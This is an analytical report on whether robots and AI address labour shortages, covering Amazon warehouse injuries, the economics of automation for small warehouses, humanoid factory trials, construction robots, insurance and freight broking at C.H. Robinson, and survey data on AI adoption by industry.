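The best independent evidence is mixed. In an April 2025 paper in *ILR Review*, a labour relations journal, Brad Greenwood and his co-authors compared Amazon's robotic and traditional warehouses. Severe injuries were 40% lower in the robotic ones, but minor injuries, such as strains and sprains, were 77% higher. The robots remove lifting and walking, but workers then stand at a station repeating the same movements at a faster pace. The researchers also studied Reddit posts by Amazon workers, which fit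 this account. Workers found the robotic sites easier on the body but more mentally draining.

Whether total injuries rise depends on the initial mix of severe and minor injuries. With robots, a warehouse that had five severe and five minor injuries a year would have three severe and about nine minor, which is a higher total but arguably a better outcome. The total falls only if more than about two-thirds of injuries were severe to begin with. This may partly explain why the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, found higher overall injury rates at Amazon's robotic sites in data for 2017–2020. The coalition has an interest in the result, but it used injury records that Amazon had filed with the government.

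Greenwood told Issue Number One that the extra throughput was "causing injuries and resulting in turnover". If he is right, robots can add to turnover as well as fill vacancies. An employer that installs robots to cope with turnover, then sets workers' pace by how fast the robots deliver, may have fewer jobs but still struggle to fill them.

Robots also change the work that remains for people. Stenlund (2026) reports in *Robotar dominerar på Amazons lagergolv* that Business Insider visited an Amazon warehouse in Tracy, California, where hundreds of robots move goods and sort packages, and found that more of the staff there now monitor, maintain and troubleshoot machines. These jobs pay better, but people who pack boxes do not automatically qualify for them. Lavia surveyed 322 people who make technology decisions for warehouses and describes labour problems as one of the main barriers to automation,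 because firms lack people who can run and repair the equipment.

### The cost case for a small warehouse

Most warehouse operators are much smaller than Amazon. ASCI, a supply-chain company in Anchorage, Alaska, struggles to find workers because oil, gas and mining firms compete for them. But René de Koster, a professor emeritus at Erasmus University Rotterdam, told Issue Number One that some automation systems are "so costly, it's very hard to earn them back".

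Scale explains most of the difference. In this invented example, a storage system that brings goods to the picker halves the number of pickers. Each picker costs $50,000 a year including benefits. The small version of the system costs $3 million and the large one $20 million. Both last ten years, and annual maintenance costs 5% of the purchase price. The example ignores interest.

| Warehouse | Pickers before | Pickers after | Labour saved a year | System's cost a year | Gain |
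|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, one shift | 12 | 6 | $300,000 | $450,000 | −$150,000 |
| Small, two shifts | 24 | 12 | $600,000 | $450,000 | +$150,000 |
| Large | 240 | 120 | $6 million | $3 million | +$3 million |

The small warehouse should buy the system if it has enough orders to run two shifts, whether or not workers are scarce. With one shift, even a bad shortage may not justify buying it. Suppose three of the 12 posts stay empty all year, and each picker's work earns the firm $10,000 more than it costs. The firm makes $90,000 with nine pickers, although it has to turn some customers away. With the machine and six pickers, it could fill every order but would lose $30,000.

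Small operators also worry about being stuck with the wrong equipment. Komar Distribution Services, which stores goods for other companies in three states, uses a robotic storage system and a robotic sorter but does not want full automation. Its vice president of sales, Eric Ritchey, said that robots handle only certain sizes and shapes, so a building designed around them could shut out future customers. Workers can switch from packing shoes one day to packing lamps the next. Renting a few mobile robots reduces the risk, and Lavia expects such flexible equipment to make automation accessible to smaller firms.

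### General-purpose robots

Makers of humanoid robots hope to remove that rigidity with a machine that can learn whatever the customer needs. The most impressive factory result so far came in November 2026, when Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements.

Google, Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik tested Apollo 2 humanoids on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The robots did kitting, which meant taking loose metal brackets from bins in the order the line needed them and putting each in the right container. One model kept track of the sequence while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

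Kitting is real factory work, so this is better evidence than a stage demonstration. But 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) points out that DeepMind did not disclose how long each task took, how many attempts it counted or how fast the line was moving. The number of attempts matters because 24 successes in 25 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%, while 480 in 500 would narrow the range to roughly 94–98%.

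Other tasks went less well, though progress was fast. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) compares the new model with an earlier baseline:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Brushing rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

The previous version, released in July, scored 92% at unscrewing a light bulb but only 36% at screwing one in, according to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. It picked things up from a shelf 76% of the time and from the floor 46% of the time. DeepMind acknowledged then that work with several fingers was still difficult. Its product page for the new model, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, advertises "human-level dexterity", a claim that is hard to reconcile with the model's performance with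 the dustpan.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, gave ordinary language models control of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid and set them ten household and industrial tasks, with practice episodes beforehand. It published the results in November in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. A real factory would probably produce a lower score, because the simulation leaves out worn joints, greasy parts and passers-by. Results also depend on how much of the movement the model has to handle itself. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) varied this from direct motor commands to much more general instructions.

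### Why 96% may not be enough

A job usually consists of many steps, and each one adds to the chance of failure. If a robot completes each step with probability p, failures are independent and it cannot correct a mistake, its chance of completing all n steps is pⁿ. For 20 steps at 96% each, that is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 82% | 44% | 13% |
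| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

To finish 20 steps 95% of the time, a robot needs a success rate of about 99.7% on each step, or roughly one failure in 390. What Mercedes and DeepMind counted as a task also matters. If a task was a whole kit of 20 brackets, the success rate for a single bracket would be about 99.8%, which is excellent.

Second attempts make a robot much more likely to finish a long task. If it can detect every failed grasp and try once more with the same odds, its success rate per step rises from 96% to 99.84%, and it completes 20 steps 97% of the time. If it can detect and undo only half of its failures, it completes them 66% of the time. A dropped bracket is easier to recover from than a hole drilled through a water pipe.

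At a fixed station, a nearby worker can also fix the robot's failures. Suppose a robot places 150 brackets an hour, fails on six and needs two minutes of help each time. One attendant could then look after five robots, if they never failed at the same moment. If a person places 300 brackets an hour, the five robots do the work of two and a half people but need one attendant, so they save one and a half jobs. That is three-tenths of a job per robot, so a humanoid would have to be very cheap to be worth buying. Faster movement would help as much as fewer mistakes, so it matters that DeepMind did not report the speed.

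### Machines on building sites

Construction robots do best where a building is new, large and repetitive, and where the contractor has an accurate digital plan.

Before building a wall, workers mark its position on the floor with tape measures and chalk lines. Dusty Robotics, a Californian company, makes a small wheeled robot that prints the plan on the concrete at full size, though people still have to prepare the file and sweep the floor. The company advertises an accuracy of a sixteenth of an inch.

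Hilti, a toolmaker based in Liechtenstein, sells a robot called Jaibot that drills holes in ceilings for pipes, ducts and cable trays. An operator moves it into place, a surveying instrument determines its position, and the robot drills the holes within its reach. Many electricians would gladly give up overhead drilling because it is dusty and hard on the shoulders.

How much labour such a robot saves depends on the site. In a hypothetical case, a worker takes three minutes to drill a hole. The robot takes one minute but needs two hours to set up, and its operator stays with it throughout. Both take the same time for 60 holes. On an office floor with 1,000 holes, the robot cuts the work from 50 hours to about 19. In a kitchen with 12 holes, it takes more than two hours, while the worker would need 36 minutes.

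Much of a mason's work remains even when a machine lays the bricks. Construction Robotics, an American company, claimed in 2015 that its machine SAM could lay 800 to 1,200 bricks a day, against 300 to 600 for a mason, but SAM has not transformed the trade in the decade since. A mason has to work alongside it to finish the joints and build the corners, and someone must keep it supplied. If SAM and one mason lay 1,000 bricks a day, and a mason alone lays 450, together they do the work of 2.2 masons, so the machine saves a little over one.

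The Californian company Canvas built a machine that finishes drywall by spraying joint compound over the seams between boards and sanding it smooth. Canvas has claimed that the machine cuts the time needed to finish a room from about seven days to two. Much of the usual week is drying time, however, so the machine saves less labour than time, and people still hang the boards.

These machines are most useful on projects like the data centres that have made electricians scarce, but even there the effect is modest. If drilling takes 5% of electricians' hours and a robot does four-fifths of it, a site with 500 electricians needs 20 fewer. Contractors may save more labour by assembling racks of pipe and cable in a workshop and delivering them whole. Workshops have fixed stations, good light and repeated tasks, which also make the work easier for robots to take on later.

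### An electrician in an old house

Suppose the lights in a house built in the 1920s go out whenever it rains. The electrician asks when the trouble started and whether anyone has worked on the roof. Water in a junction box seems likely, but nobody has labelled the circuits, and an owner in the 1970s added wiring that does not appear on any plan. The electrician switches off the supply, checks that the wires are dead, and tests the circuits one section at a time. The fault is above a bedroom, at the far end of a crawl space two feet high.

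A robot on a Mercedes line handles the same bins every day, and engineers can move any bin that is in its way. To work in the crawl space, which engineers can't rearrange, the robot would have to climb a ladder, cross joists without putting a foot through the ceiling and squeeze past a chimney before it could start on an unfamiliar connection. The job has far more than 20 steps, and several of them allow no second attempt.

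Robots may need a sense of touch less than people once thought. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a designer of test tasks for humanoids said he had expected that putting a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. Robots from the start-up Physical Intelligence did both using cameras alone, after people had demonstrated each task hundreds of times by remote control. But the work has to be visible to a camera, and an electrician pushing a cable down inside a wall works by feel, as does one handling old insulation that crumbles if it bends too far.

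Someone also has to be responsible for electrical work, because bad wiring can start a fire years later. American electricians generally work under a licensed contractor, who takes out the permit and corrects whatever the inspector rejects. A robot cannot hold a licence, so a qualified person would have to check even a capable robot's work, and for a small repair the check could take nearly as long as the job. States could change these rules, but they would first want a long safety record, which nobody is collecting.

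### AI tools for tradespeople

Software can already help tradespeople with talking, writing and looking things up. Companies such as ServiceTitan and Jobber sell contractors programs that answer the phone, draft quotes and schedule visits. A plumber can also photograph an unfamiliar boiler and ask a general chatbot what the error code means. Diagnosing an electrical fault in an old house may be easier to automate than crawling in to reach it, since an AI model could well suggest water in a junction box before the electrician arrives.

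As a hypothetical example, an electrician might spend 28 hours a week on electrical work and 12 on travel, phone calls and paperwork. Software that saved three of those 12 hours would allow 11% more electrical work without a robot or an apprentice. The real gain is probably smaller, because many electricians work for firms that already employ office staff. But the United States has about 820,000 electricians, so even a 3% gain would equal the work of nearly 25,000 more.

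Good measurements of these tools are scarce, and most published figures come from companies that sell them. In the nearest careful study, which concerns office work, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents. They found that an AI assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by about 15%, with the largest gains among the least experienced. If apprentices benefited in the same way, they could do useful work sooner. They would still have to complete the hours that the law requires, and wrong suggestions would be more dangerous in electrical work than in customer support.

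### Which shortages these machines could ease

The table gives a rough judgement of what each technology could do by about 2030.

| Technology | Shortage it could ease | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf-moving, sorting and unloading robots | High turnover in heavy jobs at large warehouses | Too expensive at low volumes |
| Robot arms for picking | Growth in online orders at the largest firms | Reliability with mixed goods |
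| Humanoids | A few fixed stations in factories and warehouses | Speed, price and small numbers |
| Layout and drilling robots | Electricians and fitters on data centres and other big sites | They do a small share of the hours |
| AI tools for quotes, scheduling and diagnosis | Qualified tradespeople in repair work | Somebody still has to do the job |

Robots are poorly suited to filling seasonal labour shortages. A retailer that needs extra packers for eight weeks would have to pay for a robot all year, which helps to explain why Amazon still hires so many people for the holidays. There are also too few humanoid robots to make much difference yet, as even Agility's largest known contract is for only 1,000.

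Automation also requires electricians, who are among the hardest workers to find. They install the robots' power supply and repair their motors and controls, and factories already pay them more than electrical contractors do. Many new automated warehouses could therefore reduce the demand for packers while drawing electricians away from the contractors who wire houses.

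## Case evidence from insurance and freight broking

Insurance broking is a test of the shortage argument in office work, where AI does not face the physical obstacles that robots do. Freight brokers also work mostly by email, telephone and spreadsheet, and they are a useful comparison because one of the largest American firms discloses its headcount and some of its output.

### What an insurance broker does

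Suppose a roofing company with 40 employees needs insurance for its 15 vans, injuries to its workers and damage to customers' buildings. Its broker first collects data, including payroll for each kind of job, drivers' records and several years of claims. Much of this arrives as scanned documents, and somebody types it into application forms.

The broker then picks perhaps six insurers willing to cover roofers and sends each a description of the business. Underwriters, who decide for an insurer which risks to accept and at what price, write back with questions. Three make an offer. The cheapest costs $12,000 a year less than the others, but a clause deep in the policy excludes fires caused by open flames. This company seals flat roofs with torches, so the broker advises it to choose one of the more expensive policies.

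Once the client has chosen a policy, the broker handles the routine paperwork. A builder won't let roofers onto a site without a certificate of insurance, a short summary of their cover, and a busy contractor may need hundreds a year. If a roof catches fire, the broker reports the claim, helps the client assemble evidence and argues with the insurer over the payment. Insurers usually pay the broker a commission, so a broker that serves the same clients with fewer staff keeps the savings.

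A language model can read the forms, draft the emails, compare the clauses and prepare the certificates. Finding out about the torches is harder because the client may not think to mention them.

### Staffing in insurance

Insurance employed 2.98 million Americans in January 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Insurance Carriers and Related Activities* (2026). That was more than 54,000 fewer than at the end of 2024, according to Becker's *Insurance industry job cuts continue to climb*, and 2025 was the first year since 2020 in which the total fell. *Insurance industry employment shows disturbing declines* (Hilton, 2026) gives preliminary falls of 5,700 in March 2026, 9,100 in April and 10,700 in May. The total covers insurers as well as agencies and brokerages, so cuts at health insurers, for example, could hide growth at brokers.

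Some evidence points to scarcity. Unemployment in the industry was only 1.9% in January, though it had been 3% a month earlier and people who retire do not count as unemployed. The workforce is also fairly old. *How AI can help solve insurance industry's talent crisis*, published by Workday, which sells personnel software, cites the US Chamber of Commerce as saying that less than a quarter of the industry's workers are under 35. The share is about a third in the whole American workforce, but that includes many teenagers and students in shops and restaurants, whom insurers rarely employ.

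BLS expects employment in financial services to grow by 3% by 2034, according to PropertyCasualty360's *2026 trend forecast* (2026), which does not suggest a surge in demand for workers. The same article reports that 81% of independent agents surveyed were somewhat or very concerned, and presents this as a sign of anxiety about hiring. Pay is a better test of a shortage, because agents can report concern without having trouble hiring.

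The median insurance sales agent earns $62,270, according to BLS, up about 22% from $50,940 in May 2019. Pay across all occupations rose 28% between 2019 and 2025. Like electricians, agents still earn more than most people, but by a smaller margin than before. The category includes both people who sell car insurance and brokers who advise factories, so a shortage of these brokers might not show up in the median.

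Experienced commercial brokers seem to be hard to hire. When the British broker Howden set up in the United States in 2025, it recruited so many people from rival firms that several of those firms sued. One, Brown & Brown, said that about 275 of its staff had left for Howden. These brokers are valuable largely because clients tend to follow them when they change firms. Poaching them raises their pay but, as with truck drivers who move between fleets, does not increase the industry's workforce.

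The best-known hiring survey, run by the recruitment firm Jacobson with the broker Aon, covers insurers, not brokers. In The Jacobson Group's *Q1 2026 Insurance Labor Market Study Results* (2026), half of the companies planned to add staff and 43% planned no change, the highest share in 15 years. According to Carrier Management (2026), Jeff Rieder of Aon thought some insurers might be pausing recruitment until they saw how AI worked out. He also mentioned profits and earlier investments in technology.

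By the summer, 49% of companies planned to add staff and 11% planned cuts, according to Risk & Insurance's *Insurers Plan Modest Hiring Growth* (2026). Automation was the most common reason for planning cuts. But such plans have been a poor guide to actual hiring. Companies expected staff numbers to grow by 1.03% in the year to July 2026, and they grew by 0.21%. Even that is more favourable than the official figures, perhaps because shrinking firms are less likely to answer the survey.

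Of the large companies, 28% were hiring, compared with 62% of the small ones. This suggests that automation is not mainly a remedy for unfilled posts, since the firms with the most money to spend on it were the least likely to be hiring.

### The forecast of 400,000 departures

Articles about the insurance labour shortage often cite a forecast that about 400,000 workers will leave, though nearly every detail of the forecast except that number has changed.

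| Where it appears | Who leaves, and when | Credited to |
|---|---|---|
| Araullo | Attrition by 2026 | BLS |
| Workday | Attrition by 2026 | BLS |
| Insurance Thought Leadership | Retirements from 2021 to the end of 2026 | BLS |
| PropertyCasualty360, May 2026 | Departures over the next decade | "Industry estimates" |

Araullo's *US insurance sector to lose around 400,000 workers by 2026* also cites the consultancy RSM. The retirement version of the forecast comes from Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurance Industry Faces Critical Talent Shortage*, and the ten-year version from PropertyCasualty360's *From classrooms to carriers* (2026). In the mid-2010s, recruitment campaigns were already citing 400,000 posts to fill by 2020. No known BLS publication contains the forecast. The figure may be the sum of several BLS projections for single occupations, but that is a guess.

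Even if the number is right, it is not alarming. Suppose people work in insurance for 40 years and the workforce contains equal numbers of every age. One worker in 40 then retires each year, or about 75,000 out of three million. An industry with this ordinary age profile would have 450,000 retirements over six years, which is more than the forecast, and 750,000 over ten. "Attrition" is an even weaker basis for concern because it includes people who change jobs. In the Jacobson survey, 7.6% of insurers' staff left voluntarily in a year. At that rate, an industry of three million would have about 228,000 such departures annually, many of them to other insurers.

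A departure also creates a vacancy only if the employer wants a replacement, and employment has been falling since early 2025.

### AI at insurance brokers

Start-ups such as Harper and WithCoverage describe themselves as AI-based brokerages, and each has raised more than $40 million. Their software does much of the form-filling and comparison, and licensed staff deal with clients. In December 2025, WTW, one of the world's largest brokers, agreed to pay up to $1.3 billion for Newfront, a San Francisco broker built around its own software. Two months earlier, Marsh, the largest, had announced a three-year programme to save about $400 million, partly through automation.

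These deals suggest interest, and Marsh's programme suggests a wish to cut costs, but they do not show how much work the software does. Clients per employee would be the natural measure, but private start-ups do not have to publish it. Revenue per employee at a large broker is no substitute, because commissions rise whenever insurance gets more expensive.

Investors have sometimes assumed that AI will change insurance broking quickly. In February 2026 the comparison site Insurify launched an app inside ChatGPT, and WTW's shares fell by about 12% in a day. Insurify mainly helps people compare car insurance, which is very different from arranging cover for a roofing company or an oil refinery.

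### What a freight broker does

A freight broker matches loads with trucks and usually owns no trucks. Say a food company emails on Monday for a refrigerated truck from Chicago to Atlanta on Thursday. The broker quotes $2,500 and finds a carrier that will do the job for $2,200. The broker then checks the carrier's licence, insurance and safety record, books a time at each warehouse, tracks the truck and deals with any breakdown. Afterwards it collects proof of delivery and pays the carrier. The $300 difference has to cover all of this. Nearly 28,000 American brokers arrange about a third of the country's freight, according to Husch Blackwell's *Supreme Court clears path for negligent hiring claims against transportation brokers* (2026).

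C.H. Robinson handled about 37 million shipments in 2025, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), an annual report to American regulators. At the end of the year it had 11,855 employees and used more than 30 AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a task on their own. The agents quote prices, process orders and arrange appointments. Older software struggled with this work because customers send their requests in ordinary emails, each worded differently.

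C.H. Robinson has a financial incentive to save labour whether or not it has vacancies. After paying the carriers, it kept about $2.6 billion from transport services, or $70 a shipment. It expects to spend $1.25–1.35 billion on personnel in 2026, according to TTNews' *C.H. Robinson vows appeal of $604 million verdict*. That is about $35 for each shipment it handled in 2025. If each employee handled 10% more shipments, the company could save nearly $120 million a year.

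### Fewer people, more shipments

C.H. Robinson's workforce has fallen by nearly a third from about 17,400 at the end of 2022. AI did not cause the whole decline, since a long freight slump had begun in 2022 and the company sold its European road business in February 2025. It announced 650 redundancies in November 2022, before it had language-model agents that could do employees' work.

Output per person is more informative. Each C.H. Robinson employee in North America handled 40% more shipments a day in the third quarter of 2025 than at the end of 2022, according to FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson’s AI strategy boosts 2026 financial forecast*. The sale of the European business does not explain the increase, because the figure covers only North America. At that rate, the company can move the same freight with 29% fewer people, or 40% more with the same number. Some of the gain may come from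 tighter management or from dropping customers whose loads took a lot of work, and the company does not separate these effects from those of AI.

C.H. Robinson's average headcount was 10.8% lower in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, even though truckload volume had risen. The company attributed its lower personnel costs to the European sale, cost cutting and higher productivity. It also recorded charges for reducing its workforce, so it was not short of staff, at least in the jobs it cut.

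C.H. Robinson executives have since said that the company will not need to add back the people it has shed, even if freight volumes recover, according to the summary of a January 2026 investor call in StatementDog's *羅賓遜全球物流 (CHRW) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Revenue rose 19.3% in the second quarter of 2026, but this is weak evidence for the prediction because trucking rates had jumped. Tracking shipments and staff numbers through a full recovery would test it better.

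The same caution applies to Expeditors, which arranges air and sea freight. Its revenue rose 42% in the third quarter of 2026 while its headcount grew by 1%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Expeditors International Q3 2026* (2026). The firm clearly handled more freight with few extra staff, but 42% exaggerates how much more, because demand from companies building AI data centres had pushed up prices as well as volumes.

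In October, C.H. Robinson launched AI agents for international freight that it says cut the time for a quote from days to minutes (The STAT Trade Times, *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays*, 2026). The faster turnaround is little evidence of labour savings, because a quote that takes two days may involve 20 minutes of work and a long wait in somebody's inbox.

The company also agreed that month to buy a rival, RXO, for $5.8 billion (BNN Bloomberg, *C.H. Robinson to buy for US$5.8 billion in truck broking expansion*, 2026). It expects to save $300 million a year within two years (The STAT Trade Times, *C.H. Robinson to acquire RXO in $5.8bn deal*, 2026). C.H. Robinson spends about $110,000 a year per employee, so the savings would equal about 2,700 jobs if they all came from staff. The real number is probably lower, since merged companies also save on offices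 and software. Fisher (2026), in *C.H. Robinson’s $5.8B RXO acquisition aims to lead freight consolidation*, describes AI integration as part of the deal's appeal. Moving RXO's freight onto a system that needs fewer people per shipment would be a way to cut costs, not a response to unfilled posts.

### Licences and old software

American states license people who sell insurance. A beginner can usually pass the exam after a few weeks of study, so licensing cannot sustain a shortage for years the way an electrician's apprenticeship can. Licensing does limit what software may do, because a licensed person or firm has to answer for the software's recommendations.

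A freight brokerage must hold a federal licence and post a bond. Its ordinary staff don't need licences, although customs brokers do. The brokerage can therefore let software handle quoting and booking without a licensed employee approving each load. This is probably one reason AI agents have advanced further in freight broking than in insurance advice.

Old software slows both industries. Insurance agencies often keep client records in one system and retype the data into a separate website for each insurer. An AI agent can do the retyping, but it may fail when an insurer redesigns a page. C.H. Robinson has its own platform, connected to 44 outside systems, and about 800 technology staff. If each employee costs $200,000 a year, the total is $160 million, or a little over $4 a shipment. A broker with 100,000 shipments a year would pay $10 a shipment for just five such employees, so most small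 firms have to rent their tools.

Some clients also want to deal with a person. C.H. Robinson lists people and relationships first among its competitive advantages, ahead of AI, although its small customers can already book a truck online without speaking to anyone. In insurance, business owners probably want a person more after a warehouse fire than when they need a certificate of insurance quickly.

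### Liability for bad advice

When an insurance broker overlooks an exclusion and the client suffers an uninsured loss, the client can sue the broker. In an invented example, a program that compares policies misses an important exclusion in 2% of cases. One in 100 of these misses leads to a lawsuit that costs $500,000. Having a person check each comparison costs $60 and catches nine out of ten misses.

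| Program's error rate | Expected lawsuits per policy, no check | Check plus remaining lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $100 | $70 |
| 0.5% | $25 | $62.50 |

The firm should keep the checker at the higher error rate, but at the lower rate only for large policies, so a modest improvement in the software could quickly remove much of this work. The calculation leaves out client losses that never reach court, which regulators might care about more than the broker does.

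Freight brokers faced a different legal risk in 2026. Shawn Montgomery had lost a leg when a truck hit his tractor-trailer, and he argued that the broker, C.H. Robinson, had been careless in hiring the truck's carrier. A federal law stops states from regulating brokers' prices, routes and services, and a lower court had held that it also blocked his claim. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed on 14 May in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), because the law leaves states free to regulate motor-vehicle safety.

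The ruling lets such cases go ahead but does not make brokers liable for every crash. A claimant still has to prove that the broker failed to take reasonable care, a duty that the law firm Vorys says existed before the ruling. According to AJC's *Supreme Court says man who lost leg can sue major logistics company* (2026), Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned that the costs could "cascade through the economy" and added that truck safety is a matter of life and death.

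Two months later, a Texas jury returned the $604 million verdict over a 2021 crash that killed three people. Lockridge (2026) reports in *$604 Million Verdict Tests Broker Liability After Supreme Court Ruling* that the jury gave C.H. Robinson the largest share of the blame. C.H. Robinson is appealing, saying that the carrier held the government's highest safety rating and that the jury wrongly treated the driver as a C.H. Robinson employee. The carrier had safely delivered nearly 270 earlier loads for the company.

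This could either encourage or discourage AI adoption. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring, in *Bad match, big consequences* (2026), advise brokers to set a policy for choosing carriers and document every check. Software can do this for each load without skipping a step. But a program that checked only the official rating would also have approved the Texas carrier. If brokers add checks on crash records and inspections, the program's log may help or hurt their defence. It could hurt, for example, if it shows that somebody ignored a warning.

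Verdicts of this size can wipe out much of the savings from automation. If an AI agent saves $10 a load on ten million loads a year, the broker gains $100 million, but one extra $50 million verdict a year would take half of that. C.H. Robinson's executives expect higher insurance costs to squeeze smaller brokers and lead to mergers, according to MarketBeat's *C.H. Robinson Worldwide sees freight broker shakeout, downplays insurance hit* (2026). They have an interest in saying so, but if they are right, more freight will pass through the firms that can best afford to develop AI.

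### Hiring trouble or cost

Cost explains C.H. Robinson's adoption of AI better than a labour shortage does. Turnover was 19% in 2025, and only 11 points of that were voluntary. The company was letting people go while it automated, and it measures success in shipments per person. The freight slump gave it a strong reason to save money and left plenty of experienced brokers looking for work.

The evidence from insurance is more mixed. Employment could fall because employers cannot find people or because they want fewer, and other figures help to distinguish the two causes.

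| Sign | If employers cannot hire | If they want fewer people | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | Gets harder | Gets easier | Easier in nine of 12 job categories |
| Voluntary turnover | Rises | Falls | 7.6%, down 1.6 points |
| Dismissals and redundancies | Fall | Rise | 3.2%, down 1.1 points |
| Agents' pay | Outpaces other pay | Lags behind | 22% since 2019, against 28% |
| Vacancies | Rise | Fall | Rose in finance and insurance |

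Recruiting, voluntary turnover and pay suggest weaker demand for staff. The fall in dismissals does not fit a wave of AI redundancies, though employers can also shrink their workforce by not replacing people who leave. Vacancies are the best evidence for the employers' case, but the finance and insurance figures include banks, and October's increase equalled more than half of September's total, so it is probably partly noise.

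While 18% of companies said hiring had become more difficult, 17% said it had become easier. The insurers' complaint is most believable for actuaries, technology staff and executives, who are the hardest to recruit. AI that prepares certificates does not fill those posts, and it may add to the demand for technology staff.

AI could also make experienced brokers scarcer later on. For example, a firm might have 20 senior advisers, one of whom retires each year. It hires four juniors a year, trains them for five years on paperwork and simple accounts, and promotes one of the four. If AI does three-quarters of the junior work, the firm needs only one recruit a year. If one in four recruits is still promoted, the firm would gain one adviser every four years while losing four. Insurers are still hiring beginners, and they most often plan to add them in operations and claims. But both departments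 handle a lot of routine text, so AI could soon take over these jobs too.

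## Surveys, usage records and investment data: where AI goes, and why

C.H. Robinson automated its brokers' paperwork while shedding staff. If other firms do the same, AI should spread fastest where the work suits it, whether or not employers are short of workers. Business surveys broadly support this. Offices use far more AI than building sites or haulage depots, and the industries with the most vacancies are not the heaviest users.

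### AI use by industry

A quarter of American businesses used AI in late 2026, according to Census Bureau figures that Lichtenberg reports, as did more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the national average for early May at 19.8%, with 39.7% in information (a sector that includes software and publishing), 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) puts professional services at nearly 40%. In construction, transport, farming, and hotels and restaurants, fewer than one firm in ten used AI.

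Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a business used AI to produce goods or services. It now asks about any business function. The national share rose from 10% to 17.3% when the wording changed, according to Goldschlag, of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. A roofer who asks a chatbot to write an advert now counts as a user, so even the low figure for construction overstates AI use on building sites. The survey can also undercount, because a food company whose goods travel in a driverless truck may not think of itself as using AI.

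Firms also use AI mostly for office work. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed answers from about 117,000 businesses. Among those that used AI, 52% used it for sales and marketing, 45% for strategy and business development, and 41% for IT. They used it least in distribution, production and sourcing. Only about a tenth of the businesses contacted replied, and keen AI users may have been more likely to reply, but this is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between industries.

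Spending records produce a similar ranking of industries. Ramp, which provides payment cards to companies, tracks how many of its customers pay for AI. More than half did by September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The share was highest in the information sector, followed by finance and insurance, manufacturing, retail, health care, construction, and hotels and restaurants. Ramp's index leaves out free tools and AI built into other software.

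Some industries rank differently depending on the measure. Health care is low on Ramp's list but above the national average in the Census survey, at 27.6% against 24.6% in early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Construction is near the bottom of both.

European firms follow the same pattern. In Eurostat's 2024 survey of EU firms with at least ten employees, nearly half of information and communication firms used AI, as did three in ten firms in professional, scientific and technical services. No other industry reached one in six. In Britain, the share of firms with ten or more staff using AI rose from about 12% in September 2023 to about 35% in June 2026, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS).

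### What people ask AI to do

AI companies can see what people use their chatbots for. Anthropic's first Economic Index report, from February 2025, matched conversations with its Claude models to the tasks of different occupations. About 37% of the conversations concerned computer and mathematical work, which employs roughly 3% of American workers. Only 0.1% concerned farming, fishing and forestry.

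OpenAI's records looked different. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues found that programming made up only about 4% of messages, while writing made up about 40% of the work-related ones. More than 70% of messages had nothing to do with work. The study covered personal accounts but left out business accounts and programs that connect directly to OpenAI's models, where much of the coding probably took place. Claude was especially popular with programmers, so its records are skewed towards programming. Both reports are more than a year old, and people now give AI much longer tasks.

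Another weakness of chat records is that they tend to group conversations into generic activities that many occupations share, according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). A request to tidy up an email, for example, could come from a lawyer or a plumber. Bick and colleagues instead asked workers about their jobs and tasks. They found that people in many occupations used generative AI, but within most occupations fewer than half did. In the same survey, use was highest in finance and professional services and grew fastest in manufacturing, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026).

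Small firms also use AI mainly to write text. *How small businesses are really using AI around the country* (Scribner, 2026) reports on 2,474 owners who had completed a Goldman Sachs training programme. Of these, 64% used AI to write marketing material and 15% used it to write or debug software.

These usage records omit AI that runs without a chatbot, such as the Aurora software that drives trucks from Dallas to Houston and Amazon's million robots. The records are good evidence that people use chatbots for office work, but they cannot establish how much AI is used elsewhere.

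### Where the money goes

Investors do fund AI for physical work, but most AI spending is hard to assign to any one field, because the same data centre can train a model that reviews contracts and one that controls a robot arm. Companies worldwide will spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related equipment and buildings in 2026, according to Lichtenberg. Investment in general-purpose developers is also hard to assign. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026, and its customers use the same models for code, contracts and insurance forms.

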